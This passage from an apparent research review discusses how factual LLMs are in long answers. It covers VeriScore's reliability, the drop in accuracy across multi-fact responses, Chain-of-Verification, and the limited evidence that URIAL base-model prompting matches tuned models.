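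Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Automatic precision scores are therefore probably too low, and a model that states obscure facts may be marked down more than one that sticks to well-known facts.

### Knowing a fact and getting it right in a long answer

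Short factual questions are a poor substitute for this kind of test, although they are much easier to score. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 short questions, asked both separately and in groups of five that the model had to answer in one response. Almost all the models were more accurate when they got the questions separately.

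Within the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Some of this drop may be because the later questions were harder, which testers can check by comparing accuracy on the same questions asked alone. After four correct facts in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, compared with 24% after three errors in a row. The researchers see this as momentum, in which each success or error makes another more likely. But the pattern could also reflect how well the model knows each topic, since half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, and a model that knows a topic well will get most of the five facts right.

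The Chain-of-Verification study found an even larger gap on lists. When LLaMA 65B had to list, say, politicians born in Boston, only about 17% of the names it gave were correct, but it answered about 70% of questions about individual names correctly. The study therefore had the model check its own drafts by answering individual questions, which raised its score on biographies from 55.9% to 71.4% but cut the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. The method needs only examples in the prompt, so URIAL could use it too.

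### How much of the evidence is direct

It is unclear whether anyone has checked URIAL's answers claim by claim. Zhao and colleagues re-tested it using overall ratings, as the original study did. The evidence that URIAL is at least as factual as tuning therefore consists of GPT-4's overall ratings and two studies that gave base models other examples, mostly to write biographies. There is one direct test of LIMA's data, on an 8-billion-parameter model with no RLHF version for comparison.

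On present evidence, a base model with good examples probably makes fewer false claims, as a share of all its claims, than a tuned model of the Llama-2 generation, but gives less information. Newer tuned models could differ because their developers have started training them to avoid false claims.

Comparing three versions of a single base model would settle much of this. The model could write biographies and LongFact answers with URIAL, after training on LIMA's examples, and after its developer's full tuning. One fact-checker with web search should score all the answers twice, once counting irrelevant claims and once excluding them, and people should check a sample of the claims it rejects. The report should give true claims, false claims and refusals for each version, since a model can improve on one of these at the expense of another. Repeating the test with a length limit, such as 150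 words, would show whether the tuned model makes more errors only because it writes more.
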